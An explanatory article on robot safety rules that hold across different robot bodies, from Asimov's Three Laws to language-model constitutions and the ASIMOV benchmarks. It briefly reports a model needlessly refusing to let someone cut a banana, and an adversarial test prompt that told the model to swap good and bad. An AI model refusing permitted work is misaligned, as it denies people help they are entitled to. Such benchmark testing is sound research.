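# Safety principles for robots of any body: proposals, trade-offs and transfer between embodiments

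## What it means for a safety rule not to depend on a robot's body

A robot safety rule limits what a robot may do to keep it from harming people, property or itself. Engineers usually write such rules with one kind of machine in mind. A rule for a factory arm might cap the speed of its joints, and a rule for a delivery cart might set the distance it keeps from pedestrians. These rules are embodiment-specific because they name the parts, limits or abilities of one kind of robot. An embodiment-neutral rule, such as "Do not hit anyone", has the same form for every robot, even if its consequences differ from robot to robot. An engineer can do little with that rule until someone works out which movements of a particular robot would hit a person, and most of the difficulty is in that step.

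The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists as an open problem the need for safety principles that hold across robots. It reports that a weakness found in one robot often fails to carry over to another, that engineers frequently tailor protections to a single robot, task or environment, and that the field has no widely adopted classification of failures that applies across platforms.

### What counts as a robot's body

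Embodiment is a robot's physical make-up. It has four main parts, which Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, also use as the specification of a robot:

- Kinematics: how the links and joints connect, how far each joint can turn, and therefore what the robot can reach.
- Geometry: the space the robot fills, including its footprint, its height, and its wheelbase or the polygon that its feet mark out on the floor.
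- Actuation limits: the speed, acceleration, torque and braking that its motors and brakes can deliver.
- Dynamics: how the whole machine behaves in motion, such as how far it travels before it stops and how steep a slope or how high a step it can manage.

Morphology is a narrower term that covers only shape and structure. Two carts of the same model have the same morphology, but one carrying a heavy load will roll further before it stops.

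Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, count sensing and low-level control as part of embodiment too. Sensing belongs there for safety purposes because a robot cannot avoid a hazard it cannot detect. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give the example of a robot that cannot smell and so cannot tell that milk has spoiled before serving it. Ai and colleagues also point out that robots of the same design differ because of manufacturing tolerances, payloads and calibration, and that each robot changes as its actuators wear and its sensors drift. The "body" that matters to a safety rule is therefore an individual machine in its present condition, and the model number is only a rough guide to it.

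### Policies, filters and forward models

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its next action. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes a policy as a mapping from the robot's state, sensor data and instructions to a set of actions. One common type is the vision-language-action model, which takes text, camera images and information about the robot and outputs a series of movements.

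Some notation helps to show where the body comes in. Let s stand for the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a for an action. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, write the robot's behaviour over time in the usual way:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A function f determines the next state from the present state and the action. A policy picks an action for each state. A forward model is an estimate of f that predicts the result of an action. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as avoiding some set of unsafe states of the robot and its environment. A safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it if it classifies the action as unsafe, for instance because a forward model predicts that the action leads into the unsafe set.

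The body affects almost every term here. The available actions differ, since an arm with seven joints needs seven numbers per command and a wheeled base may need only two. The function f also changes, because the same push from the motors moves a light robot further than a heavy one. The unsafe set is the most likely to stay the same, since a state in which a person has a broken rib is unsafe whichever robot broke it. But some unsafe states depend on the robot's shape, such as those in which its elbow overlaps with a table.

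*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a simple safety filter in *Thea*, a system for running robots with an AI agent. The filter takes a fresh sensor reading before the robot's base moves. If no direction is free, it blocks the movement. If the way is free for a shorter distance than the agent requested, it shortens the movement to that distance. The filter is deterministic code outside the AI model, so the model cannot skip or override it. It covers the motion of the base, but the paper leaves force limits and safety around people for future work.

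A forward model can learn much of what it needs from robots with other bodies. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) describes how to train a forward model on video from many robots, using the apparent motion in the images in place of each robot's own commands. The way the world responds to movement is common to all the robots. Engineers then adjust the model to a target robot with a small amount of that robot's data, and use the model to pick the best of several actions that the policy proposes.

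### Why one policy now serves many robots

A separate safety rule for each robot made sense when every robot had its own policy. It fits less well now that developers train one policy for many robots, which they do mainly because data is scarce. Demonstrations on real robots are expensive, and *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) notes that most collection efforts serve only one platform. Pooling the data lets a robot with few demonstrations of its own benefit from those collected on other robots.

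So far, training on data from several kinds of robot has helped most where a robot has little data of its own. Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset, holds data from 22 robots at 21 institutions and covers 527 skills. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that RT-1-X, a policy trained on the pooled data, beat the original method in four of five settings where data was scarce. Where a robot already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did not beat RT-1, the version trained for that robot alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Google's model, which learned from three kinds of robot. Models trained on a single robot did poorly on a benchmark that spanned all three, but simply adding other robots' data helped less on the platform that already had a large dataset.

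Variety in the training robots seems to help in its own right. In the walking experiments of *H-Zero* (2025), policies trained on a broader set of robots did better on robots they had never controlled, especially when the set included quite different body shapes. But pooling data from different robots can also hurt performance. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) describes training on a pooled dataset in which 70% of the data was suboptimal. The four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, benefited, but the two-legged Unitree H1 and G1 did markedly worse than when they trained alone.

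*OmniAct* (Krishna, 2026) is probably the largest attempt yet to train one policy for many robot bodies. Ai and colleagues estimate that earlier datasets typically held on the order of a hundred embodiments. OmniAct was trained on one million simulated robots, all generated by a program and screened for physical feasibility. The policy receives a description of each robot's joints, their axes and their connections, placed within the scene that the camera sees. In 2,000 test episodes with robots and scenes absent from training, it completed 63.0% of the tasks, against 57.9% for the strongest alternative and 17.8% for π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. These success rates do not show how many of the failures would have broken something or hurt someone.

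A policy of this kind can end up controlling a machine that nobody considered when writing the safety rules. Either someone writes new rules for each machine, or the same rules have to apply to every machine the policy controls.

### Three ways to take the body out of a rule

One way to make a safety rule independent of a robot's body is to define it by the effect on people or the world. Sinha and colleagues give examples from the home: nobody with a peanut allergy should be served peanuts, a one-year-old should not be given a whole blueberry, and no blanket should end up on a space heater. None of these rules mentions the robot, so each applies equally to an arm on a kitchen counter and to a humanoid. A limit on how hard any machine may press against a person's chest would work the same way, because it depends on how much force the chest can withstand. The weakness of such rules is that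 they specify an outcome to avoid but not how a given robot should avoid it. The robot still needs sensors that can identify the blueberry and a forward model accurate enough to predict where its own hand will go. Sinha and colleagues add that nobody can list all such common-sense rules in advance.

Another way is to keep the same formula or procedure and supply each robot's own data. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) built a filter for robot arms this way in *X-Safe*. It needs a file that describes the arm's links and joints, a description of nearby objects, and a program, already available in simulators, that can tell whether a given pose would cause a collision. To move the filter to a different arm, an engineer supplies the new arm's file and does not have to design or train a new safety function.

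The remaining way is to learn the rule from examples, with the body as an input. A network takes in a description of the robot along with the scene, and estimates how safe the situation is for that robot. Tabbara and colleagues tried this because shared training had already worked for skills, and they wanted to know if it would work for safety. The body has to be an input because many shared policies command only the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. Two arms with different link lengths can move their grippers along the same path while their elbows sweep through different space, so the same command may be safe for one arm and cause a collision for the other. Developers usually test a learned rule on a held-out robot, which they exclude from training and use only to see whether the method transfers. Ai and colleagues caution that the label "unseen" is not very informative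 by itself, since the robot may be nearly a copy of one in the training set or nothing like any of them.

The three overlap in practice. A machine generally needs a formula or a learned model to apply a rule about effects, and a formula is only worth applying if it protects something people care about.

### An example: how much room a robot needs to stop

Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a person who is standing still. It takes a reaction time t to detect the person and begin braking, and during that time it carries on at its speed v and covers a distance v·t. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes a further v²/(2a). The total is

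stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Robots A and B are both moving at 1 m/s. Robot A reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 m to stop. Robot B reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 m.

Suppose both robots follow the rule "start to stop when a person is 0.5 m away". Robot A stops with 0.3 m to spare, so the rule is too cautious for it, and in a crowded room it will keep halting for people it could have approached safely. The same rule is unsafe for Robot B, which travels 0.3 m before its brakes act. It then has 0.2 m left to slow down in and reaches the person at about 0.77 m/s, more than three quarters of its original speed.

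The rule "always be able to stop before contact" fits both robots, and it goes on fitting them when the circumstances change:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed at 1 m/s, person standing still | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| Distance needed at 1 m/s, person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.1 m |
| Highest speed at which 0.5 m is enough, person standing still | about 1.8 m/s | about 0.74 m/s |

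The values in the middle row are larger because the person keeps walking until the robot stops, which takes 0.3 s for Robot A and 1.3 s for Robot B. The last row gives the speed limit that the same rule sets for each robot if the room allows only half a metre.

One option is to keep the fixed distance and set it for the robot that needs the most room to stop. With a gap of 0.8 m, both robots would stop in time for a person who stands still. This is reasonable where the robots are few and similar. But Robot A would keep four times the distance it needs, and the rule would fail without warning if someone brought in a third robot that needed a full metre.

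Averaging stopping distances across robots is worse. Zhong and colleagues would share perception and prediction between robots, because a door swings the same way whatever opens it, but not stopping distance. They worry that a model trained on pooled data will settle on values between those of the robots it learned from. For Robots A and B, the halfway value is 0.5 m, the same gap that lets Robot B run into someone.

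### The price of a neutral rule

A specific rule is easy to check but covers only one robot. If the rule for Robot B is "keep 0.8 m away at 1 m/s", an inspector can test it with a tape measure and a stopwatch. A neutral rule covers many robots, but checking it takes more measurement and modelling. To check that Robot B can always stop before contact, the inspector has to know its reaction time, its braking on that floor with that load, and how reliably its sensors detect people. The rule's reliability depends on the accuracy of those numbers. If someone recorded Robot B's braking as 1.5 m/s² when it was really 1 m/s², the formula would give 0.63 m instead of 0.8 m. The robot would follow the rule as calculated by its software, but would need another 17 cm to stop.

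Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, suggest that broad priorities, such as avoiding humans or treating fragile objects with care, may carry over to a new robot more readily than physical limits do. Engineers must recalculate spatial limits from the new robot's geometry, calibration, payload and tool, and contact limits depend even more closely on the particular gripper and its sensors.

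Measurement has to continue after the robot enters service. If worn brakes or a heavier load reduced Robot B's braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s², its stopping distance at 1 m/s would grow from 0.8 m to about 0.93 m. The neutral rule would still be correct as written, but a filter still using the old figure would start braking 12.5 cm too late.

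## Asimov's Three Laws and the difficulty of stating safety in words

The best-known embodiment-neutral rules come from fiction. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, had a character recite three laws built into every robot's brain. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders that people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
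3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

None of the Three Laws mentions an arm, a wheel, a weight or a speed. In Asimov's story "Runaround", they apply both to Speedy, a fast new model, and to hulking ten-year-old machines that people ride like horses.

Asimov later argued that the laws were obvious and held for every tool. In *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a guest commentary in the computer magazine COMPUTE!, he used the example of a knife. It has a handle to protect the user's fingers, a sharp edge to cut, and a tough blade to last. He called these requirements safety, effectiveness and durability, with each taking priority over those after it. Salge and Polani restate them as safety, compliance and robustness in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017).

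A robot that chooses its own actions has to work out what is safe while it is running, in situations its designers may never have considered. The comparison with a knife leaves out this difficulty, because a knife-maker decides what a safe handle is only once, when designing the knife.

### The same laws at different strengths

In *Runaround*, two engineers on Mercury send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium from a pool seventeen miles away. Hours later it is still circling the pool. Gas near the pool can corrode its iron body, so the Third Law drives it back while the Second Law drives it forward to obey the order. The Second Law outranks the Third as worded, but in Asimov's robots each law acts like a force whose strength can vary. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model because the machine was expensive, and one of the engineers had given the order casually, which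 weakened the Second Law's pull. The robot circles at the distance where the two forces balance.

If the push away from danger were inversely proportional to distance, a robot with a Third Law twice as strong would circle twice as far out. The engineers release more of the gas, but this only shifts the balance point. One of them finally walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law outweighs the other two.

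Even in the story, the laws have the same wording for every robot, but their strengths depend on the model. A strict ranking, in which the Third Law counts only when the First and Second leave a choice open, would prevent the deadlock, but it would also make a very expensive robot enter corrosive gas to obey an offhand order.

Programmers can implement a strict ranking of laws without much trouble. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a robot that works near a person and objects labelled safe or dangerous. When the person seems to be heading for a dangerous object, a planner proposes points where the robot could step in, and a simulator estimates the outcome of each. Another program ranks the proposals by the Three Laws. Dennis and Fisher checked every combination of rankings for two and three proposals and verified that the program chose a proposal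 that broke the Third Law only if all the others broke the First or the Second.

Under the First Law, this program chose whichever option kept the person further from danger. The labels and the simulator supplied the judgements about what was dangerous, so the program did not have to make them itself, which is where the difficulty begins.

### Which facts bear on a rule

A robot can apply the First Law only to the consequences it predicts, and it does not have time to predict them all. The frame problem, in its broad sense, is the difficulty of identifying which consequences matter.

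The term "frame problem" first referred to something narrower. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) describes early AI programs that moved blocks around. After each move, they had to update the block's position and record that every other fact was unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that, in ordinary logic, "painting an object changes its colour" does not imply that painting leaves the object where it was, so someone has to add that separately. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. A robot with 50 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 50,000. Logicians have more or less solved this version by formalising the default assumption that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary.

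The default does not help a robot decide where to look for the evidence. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett imagined a robot called R1 whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has stored that fact, but its planning does not include the inference that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb.

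A capable robot would take far too long to check every stored fact before every movement. One common shortcut, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a robot making tea, is to update only the facts that the goal involves. When the robot takes a cup from the cupboard, it updates the cup's position and ignores any spoon inside the cup. This shortcut is sensible for making tea but bad for safety, because hazards are often things that the task does not involve, like the bomb when R1's goal was to save its battery.

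Philosophers still disagree about how deep the problem goes. Hubert Dreyfus argued that listing the relevant facts for each situation does not solve it, because the robot must first recognise which situation it is in, which requires knowing which features are relevant. Drew McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, so nobody should demand perfection from a machine. Jerry Fodor answered that accepting a limit does not show where to draw it. Fodor's point seems the most important for a safety rule, because an engineer can tolerate some oversights but needs to know which kinds the robot will make.

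The First Law is very broad, and its clause on inaction makes it broader. A robot has to examine the action it is about to take to avoid injuring someone, but to avoid letting someone come to harm, it also has to examine its alternatives, including ways to deal with hazards it did not create. A robot with 20 possible actions at each step has 3.2 million possible five-step sequences. A narrow rule avoids most of this work. Thea's filter, for example, checks only whether the way ahead of the robot's base is free.

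### What harm looks like to a sensor

Even a robot that has narrowed its attention to the right facts still has to connect the word "harm" with something it can measure. This is an instance of the symbol grounding problem, which is how to tie symbols such as words to the things they stand for. Salge and Polani doubt that robots and people could share a language, because robots perceive the world so differently, and they point out that even a simple word like "harm" causes difficulty.

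Two hypothetical robots, C and D, have very little sensing. C is an arm that measures the torque in its joints, and D is a wheeled base with a laser scanner at ankle height.

| Event | Robot C's signal | Robot D's signal |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks towards the robot | No change | Two narrow objects come closer |
| The robot presses a person against a wall | Torque rises above what the movement needs | Distance is near zero, whether the push is light or crushing |
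| A person nearby faints | No change | A long, low object appears |
| A person scalds a hand on a kettle | No change | No change |

For Robot C, "harm" has to mean something like an unexplained rise in torque. A jammed drawer produces the same signal, and when a person causes it, the robot has already touched them. Robot D can react before contact, but its scanner may not distinguish a rolled-up carpet from someone who has fainted. An engineer would have to write a separate detection rule for each robot's body. Neither robot has any signal for the scald, so that part of the First Law has no effect on them.

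Better sensors would fill some of the gaps in the table, but someone would still have to decide which patterns in the new signals count as harm. Whether language models can now make that decision is a separate question. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) is one attempt to score them on both problems.

### Ambiguity between people

A robot that understood language as well as a person would still face people's disagreements about what words mean. Salge and Polani point out that lawyers argue in court about what counts as harm, and that people have spent decades interpreting fairly simple sentences in the amendments to the US constitution. A physiotherapy robot may hurt a patient to prevent a stiff knee later, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it had broken the First Law.

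Writing the rule in formal logic removes the ambiguity, but the result may not be what anyone meant. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home that could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It followed the principle of double effect, from Catholic theology, which allows an action with bad effects if the good ones outweigh them, but never allows a bad effect to be the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses resources. The principle therefore ruled out switching on the lights as a means of keeping people safe.

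Then they considered a fire at night, when people could see to leave only if the lights were on. The total came to +9, but the system applied the principle correctly and ruled the evacuation out, because a bad effect (the lights being on) was the means to a good one (people being safe). The developers could not agree on a repair at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a step on the way to safety.

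### Interpreting any order

The First Law has fixed wording, but the Second Law covers any order a person might give a robot, and each new order can raise its own problems of relevance and grounding. Salge and Polani consider the Second Law more demanding because it requires an unambiguous understanding of language, which people also lack.

The order given to Speedy shows how much an instruction can leave out. The engineer told the robot that they needed selenium and where to find it, then sent it to get some. He gave the order no urgency because he thought it was routine. But the station needed the selenium for protection from the sun, and both men would die without it. A human colleague might have guessed this from the state of the station.

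The meaning of an order also depends on the robot's body. "Put this on the top shelf" may be easy for a humanoid and impossible for a cart. An arm that can reach the shelf only at full stretch might drop a heavy box on the person who asked. To interpret the order safely, the robot needs a model of its own reach and strength as well as an understanding of the words. The Second Law also doesn't specify whose orders count, so as written it gives a burglar the same authority as the owner.

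### Rules for the people who build robots

Salge and Polani replace verbal rules with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Others still state the rules in words but change who has to follow them.

Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three "laws of responsible robotics" in 2009. They objected that Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety, although legally a robot is a product and liability falls on its owner or manufacturer. Their first law therefore forbids people to deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They want designers to take measures that don't require the robot to understand "harm": prepare a formal safety plan and checklists, install a recorder for use after accidents, and provide for predictable failures, for instance by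 having the robot return home when it loses its radio signal.

Murphy and Woods's second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, rather than obey everyone. A robot might ignore a hacker, and ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. The third law allows a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as control can pass smoothly between it and other agents. Designers have to identify in advance which situations call for a handover. They may also give the robot reflexes, such as software that stops it from driving into an obstacle while a remote operator is steering.

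Only the first of these laws is worded as a duty on people. A robot has to carry out the other two as it runs, and it faces the same obstacles as before. It must tell a supervisor from an intruder with whatever sensors it has, and it must recognise when a handover is due. Murphy and Woods accept that identifying people's roles needs a significant research effort.

The UK's Principles of Robotics put the responsibility on people throughout. A group from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted them in 2010 at a retreat of two UK research councils, and they appeared online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint them along with the group's reasons for rejecting Asimov's laws as practical rules. One is that no robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. The five principles, in brief, are:

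1. Do not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Do not use the illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users. A robot's machine nature should be plain.
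5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues suggest holding robots to the kind of safety standards and tests that already apply to household appliances and toys. They also suggest a register, like Britain's register of cars, to show who is responsible for a robot. The group deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers build "self-defence" into a robot. BS 8611, a British Standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporates the principles.

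The principles apply to a robot of any shape because they concern makers, sellers and users, but they rarely determine what a robot should do next. Boden and colleagues discuss a care robot that records a vulnerable person around the clock for medical purposes. They say that designers must balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. If the person tells the robot to stop recording and then collapses, the principles do not specify whether it should start again.

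The principles are just as unspecific about movement. The maker of Robot B, from the stopping example, has to design it to be safe, and an injured person should be able to find out who is responsible, but the principles do not specify how much room the robot should leave.

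## Written constitutions for robots run by language models

Large language models brought back the idea of giving the robot itself rules in words. These programs, trained on enormous amounts of text, can judge whether a proposed task breaks a written rule, so nobody has to translate the rule into code. A robot constitution is a written list of rules for a language model that chooses or checks a robot's tasks.

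### AutoRT's constitution

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early robot constitution in *AutoRT* (January 2024). They wrote it for a fleet of robots that collected training data, each an arm with seven joints on a wheeled base. Over seven months, 53 of these robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings. A language model proposed the tasks, and each supervisor watched three to five robots at a time.

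When a robot reached a table or counter, a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, described the scene. A language model then used the description and the constitution to propose tasks. A language model given a second prompt with the same constitution checked each proposal. It either rejected the task and gave a reason, or assigned it to a scripted picking routine, a learned policy or a person with remote controls.

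Slightly shortened, the constitution contained these rules:

- Foundational rules: The robot may not injure a person. It must protect itself, unless that would injure someone. It must obey people, unless that would break either of the other two rules.
- Safety rules: The robot does not attempt tasks that involve people, animals or other living things. It does not handle sharp objects or electrical ones.
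- Embodiment rules: The robot does not lift anything heavier than a book. It has only one arm, so it does not attempt tasks that need two, such as opening a bottle.

One more rule passed on the operator's current request, if there was one.

The foundational rules differ from Asimov's in two ways. One is that Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause against letting people come to harm through inaction, saying that their robots had limited agency and that they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. The first reason is easy to follow, since an arm that may lift only a book can do little for someone who has fainted. The second is less obvious, because the clause forbids inaction. Perhaps they expected a model that had to prevent all harm to find some risk in every task and do nothing.

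They also put self-protection above obedience. They thought people were more likely to ask for something that would damage the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Under AutoRT's rules, Speedy would have stayed away from the corrosive gas, and no rule would have required it to save the two engineers.

### Rewriting the rules for another robot

AutoRT's constitution puts most facts about the robot's body in a separate section, so it is fairly easy to see what a different robot would need.

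| AutoRT's rule | Robot with a second arm | Robot with a stronger arm |
|---|---|---|
| Do not injure people, protect yourself, obey | Same wording | Same wording |
| Avoid living things, sharp objects and electrical objects | Same, unless the new robot can handle some of them safely | Same, unless the new robot can handle some of them safely |
| Lift nothing heavier than a book | Separate limits for one arm and for both | A higher limit |
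| Attempt nothing that needs two arms | Delete | Same wording |

Like the embodiment rules, some of the worked examples in the checking prompt depend on the robot's body. One rejects peeling a banana because it takes two hands, and another rejects putting a new jug in the water cooler because the jug is too heavy. If an engineer changed the rules for a strong two-armed robot but left the examples alone, the model would receive contradictory instructions. The original prompt already has a small contradiction of this kind, because the safety rules exclude tasks involving living things but a worked example approves watering a plant.

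The same rule can also be harder for some robots to follow than for others. A weak arm that pushes a chair into someone's leg may only annoy them, but a stronger arm could injure them. The stronger arm's software would therefore have to predict contact more carefully to satisfy the rule.

### How often the rules worked

Ahn and colleagues examined 259 tasks that the language model had proposed in 64 scenes and judged 31 unsafe or infeasible. The check rejected 17 of the 31, along with 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. All 14 unsuitable tasks that passed the check were meant for remote control by a person, who rejected them.

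A harder test used five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. When neither prompt contained the constitution, only 5 of the 34 tasks that passed the check were safe. When both prompts contained it, 25 of the 30 that passed were safe, a large improvement that still left one in six unsafe.

The fleet had other safeguards besides the constitution. A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and supervisors could switch it off with a physical button. Someone had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier surrounded its workspace. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, even though the prompt already excluded them. Ahn and colleagues took these precautions because a language model is not guaranteed to follow its prompt.

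### Turning hospital reports into test questions

Eight handwritten rules leave out most of what can go wrong in a kitchen. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used language models to write many more rules and built the ASIMOV benchmark to test them. They use "semantic safety" to mean common-sense limits that depend on what things are, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

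Some of the test questions began as ordinary video frames from homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. The same instruction can be good in one context and bad in another, so cutting a table leg with the chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dining table.

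Other questions came from a US system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. The reports are terse, such as one about a 19-year-old man who grabbed a hot flat iron. A language model expanded these reports into short first-person scenes and added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. To make a question harder, the model could add a detail that reversed the right answer. Another set of questions posed ethical dilemmas, some drawn from science fiction.

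Most of the benchmark's nearly three million instructions are training material without human labels. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them.

### Generating and amending a constitution

Each dangerous picture also yielded rules. The chainsaw picture, for example, led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A merging program checked thousands of these rules and added a rule to the constitution only if it covered something new and did not conflict ethically with the rest.

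A language model could then amend the rules automatically. It invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law, read strictly, would stop a robot surgeon from making the cut that saves a patient. The amended version lets the robot minimise harm.

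Amending a constitution tends to make its rules longer and more general, but does not always raise its score. Five rounds of amendment raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, while ten rounds lowered the Three Laws' average from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Some of the generated rules fit certain robot bodies better than others, because the source videos showed single-armed robots and people at work. One constitution tells the robot not to swing its arm rapidly and not to put its fingers in small gaps. A wheeled cart could follow both rules and still run someone over. Another generated rule forbids touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that people delete or keep such rules depending on the site, and do not propose one constitution for every robot.

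### Short rules, long rules and the figure of 84.3%

Sermanet and colleagues scored a constitution by placing it in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, and asking whether each instruction violated it. The score is the percentage of answers that matched the benchmark's labels for whether the instruction was undesirable. They also ran the test in an adversarial mode, in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

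| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

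Short constitutions did as well as long ones in normal mode. Even "Do no harm" reached 86.3%, probably because Gemini already had a reasonable idea of harm. Longer constitutions did better when the prompt had reversed the model's sense of good and bad. A model can check a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without any view on what is good, unlike "Do what a good person would do".

The top score of 84.3% is therefore an average of 87.7% in normal mode and 80.9% under attack. Comparing it with the 58.6% for no constitution exaggerates the benefit, because without a constitution the model had to answer a different question (whether the instruction was undesirable), and the adversarial prompt told it to give the opposite of the correct answer. In normal mode, the best constitution overall scored only 4.1 percentage points higher than no constitution. That constitution is nearly 300,000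 characters long, about the length of a short novel, which makes it hard for people to review and slow for a robot to process.

No robot moved in these tests. The score measures agreement about descriptions and pictures, and it weights a needless refusal the same as a missed danger. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. That mistake did little harm, but allowing a cut while someone's hand was on the chopping board would do much more. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) adds that a robot's own actions can change the risk from one moment to the next, which a fixed question cannot capture.

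Some later work combines generated rules with a description of the robot's body. The planner prompt in *Refusals That Bend* (2026) first describes the robot's physical abilities and limits, then gives 63 general safety rules, several of which are identical to rules from the ASIMOV project. An engineer could keep the rules for a new robot and replace the description.

### Testing whether a model respects a robot's limits

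In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used ASIMOV-2.0 to test whether a model can apply the limits of a particular robot body, which the original ASIMOV benchmark was not designed to test. One prompt sets a limit of 10 kg per arm, requires both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and forbids anything heavier. The model must point to the objects in a picture that meet these limits. It fails if any point lands on an object that human raters marked as breaking them.

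There were 164 such pairs of a picture and a limit. The large models of September 2025 were good at identifying the likely injury in a written scene, and the top three averaged 92.3% accuracy. But their violation rates on the physical limits ranged from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. Limits from the gripper's shape and type caused the most errors for Claude Opus 4.1, and tied with limits from material properties as the top cause for GPT-5. One prompt described a simple clamp that could not hold an object with off-centre weight, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip.

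More computation before answering generally helped, especially in smaller models. Jindal and colleagues also trained a Gemini model on 200 examples of listing every object and marking each as allowed or not before pointing. Its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. The training had no significant effect on how accurately the model pointed, which matters because a model could avoid violations by pointing at nothing. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also describes a more aggressive test, in which one model repeatedly generates attacks on the robot's model and another grades the responses.

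ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether a model can apply limits written into the prompt. A model could score perfectly and still fail to detect that a worn motor had reduced the robot's payload from 10 kg to 8 kg. The model also has to estimate weights from appearance, and a closed cardboard box might hold pillows or books. A real robot could lift the box slightly and measure the torque in its joints, but the test does not include this step.

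Another part of the benchmark tests whether a model can identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human raters' on average. But the right answer depends on the robot, since a fast one close by could wait longer than a slow one across the room. The raters therefore had to imagine a typical robot.

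### Gemini Robotics 2 and ASIMOV-Agentic

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newer models on 30 July 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans tasks and sends each step to a vision-language-action model, which produces the movements. A smaller version of the action model runs on the robot's own computer, and developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

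ER 2 can call the action model as a tool, so it can also decide not to call it. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, released with the new models, tests this decision. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists four abilities that the benchmark covers: enforcing safety limits, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person when something is unclear. Whether a task is possible depends on the robot's body, since a shelf that a humanoid can reach may be out of range for an arm on a table.

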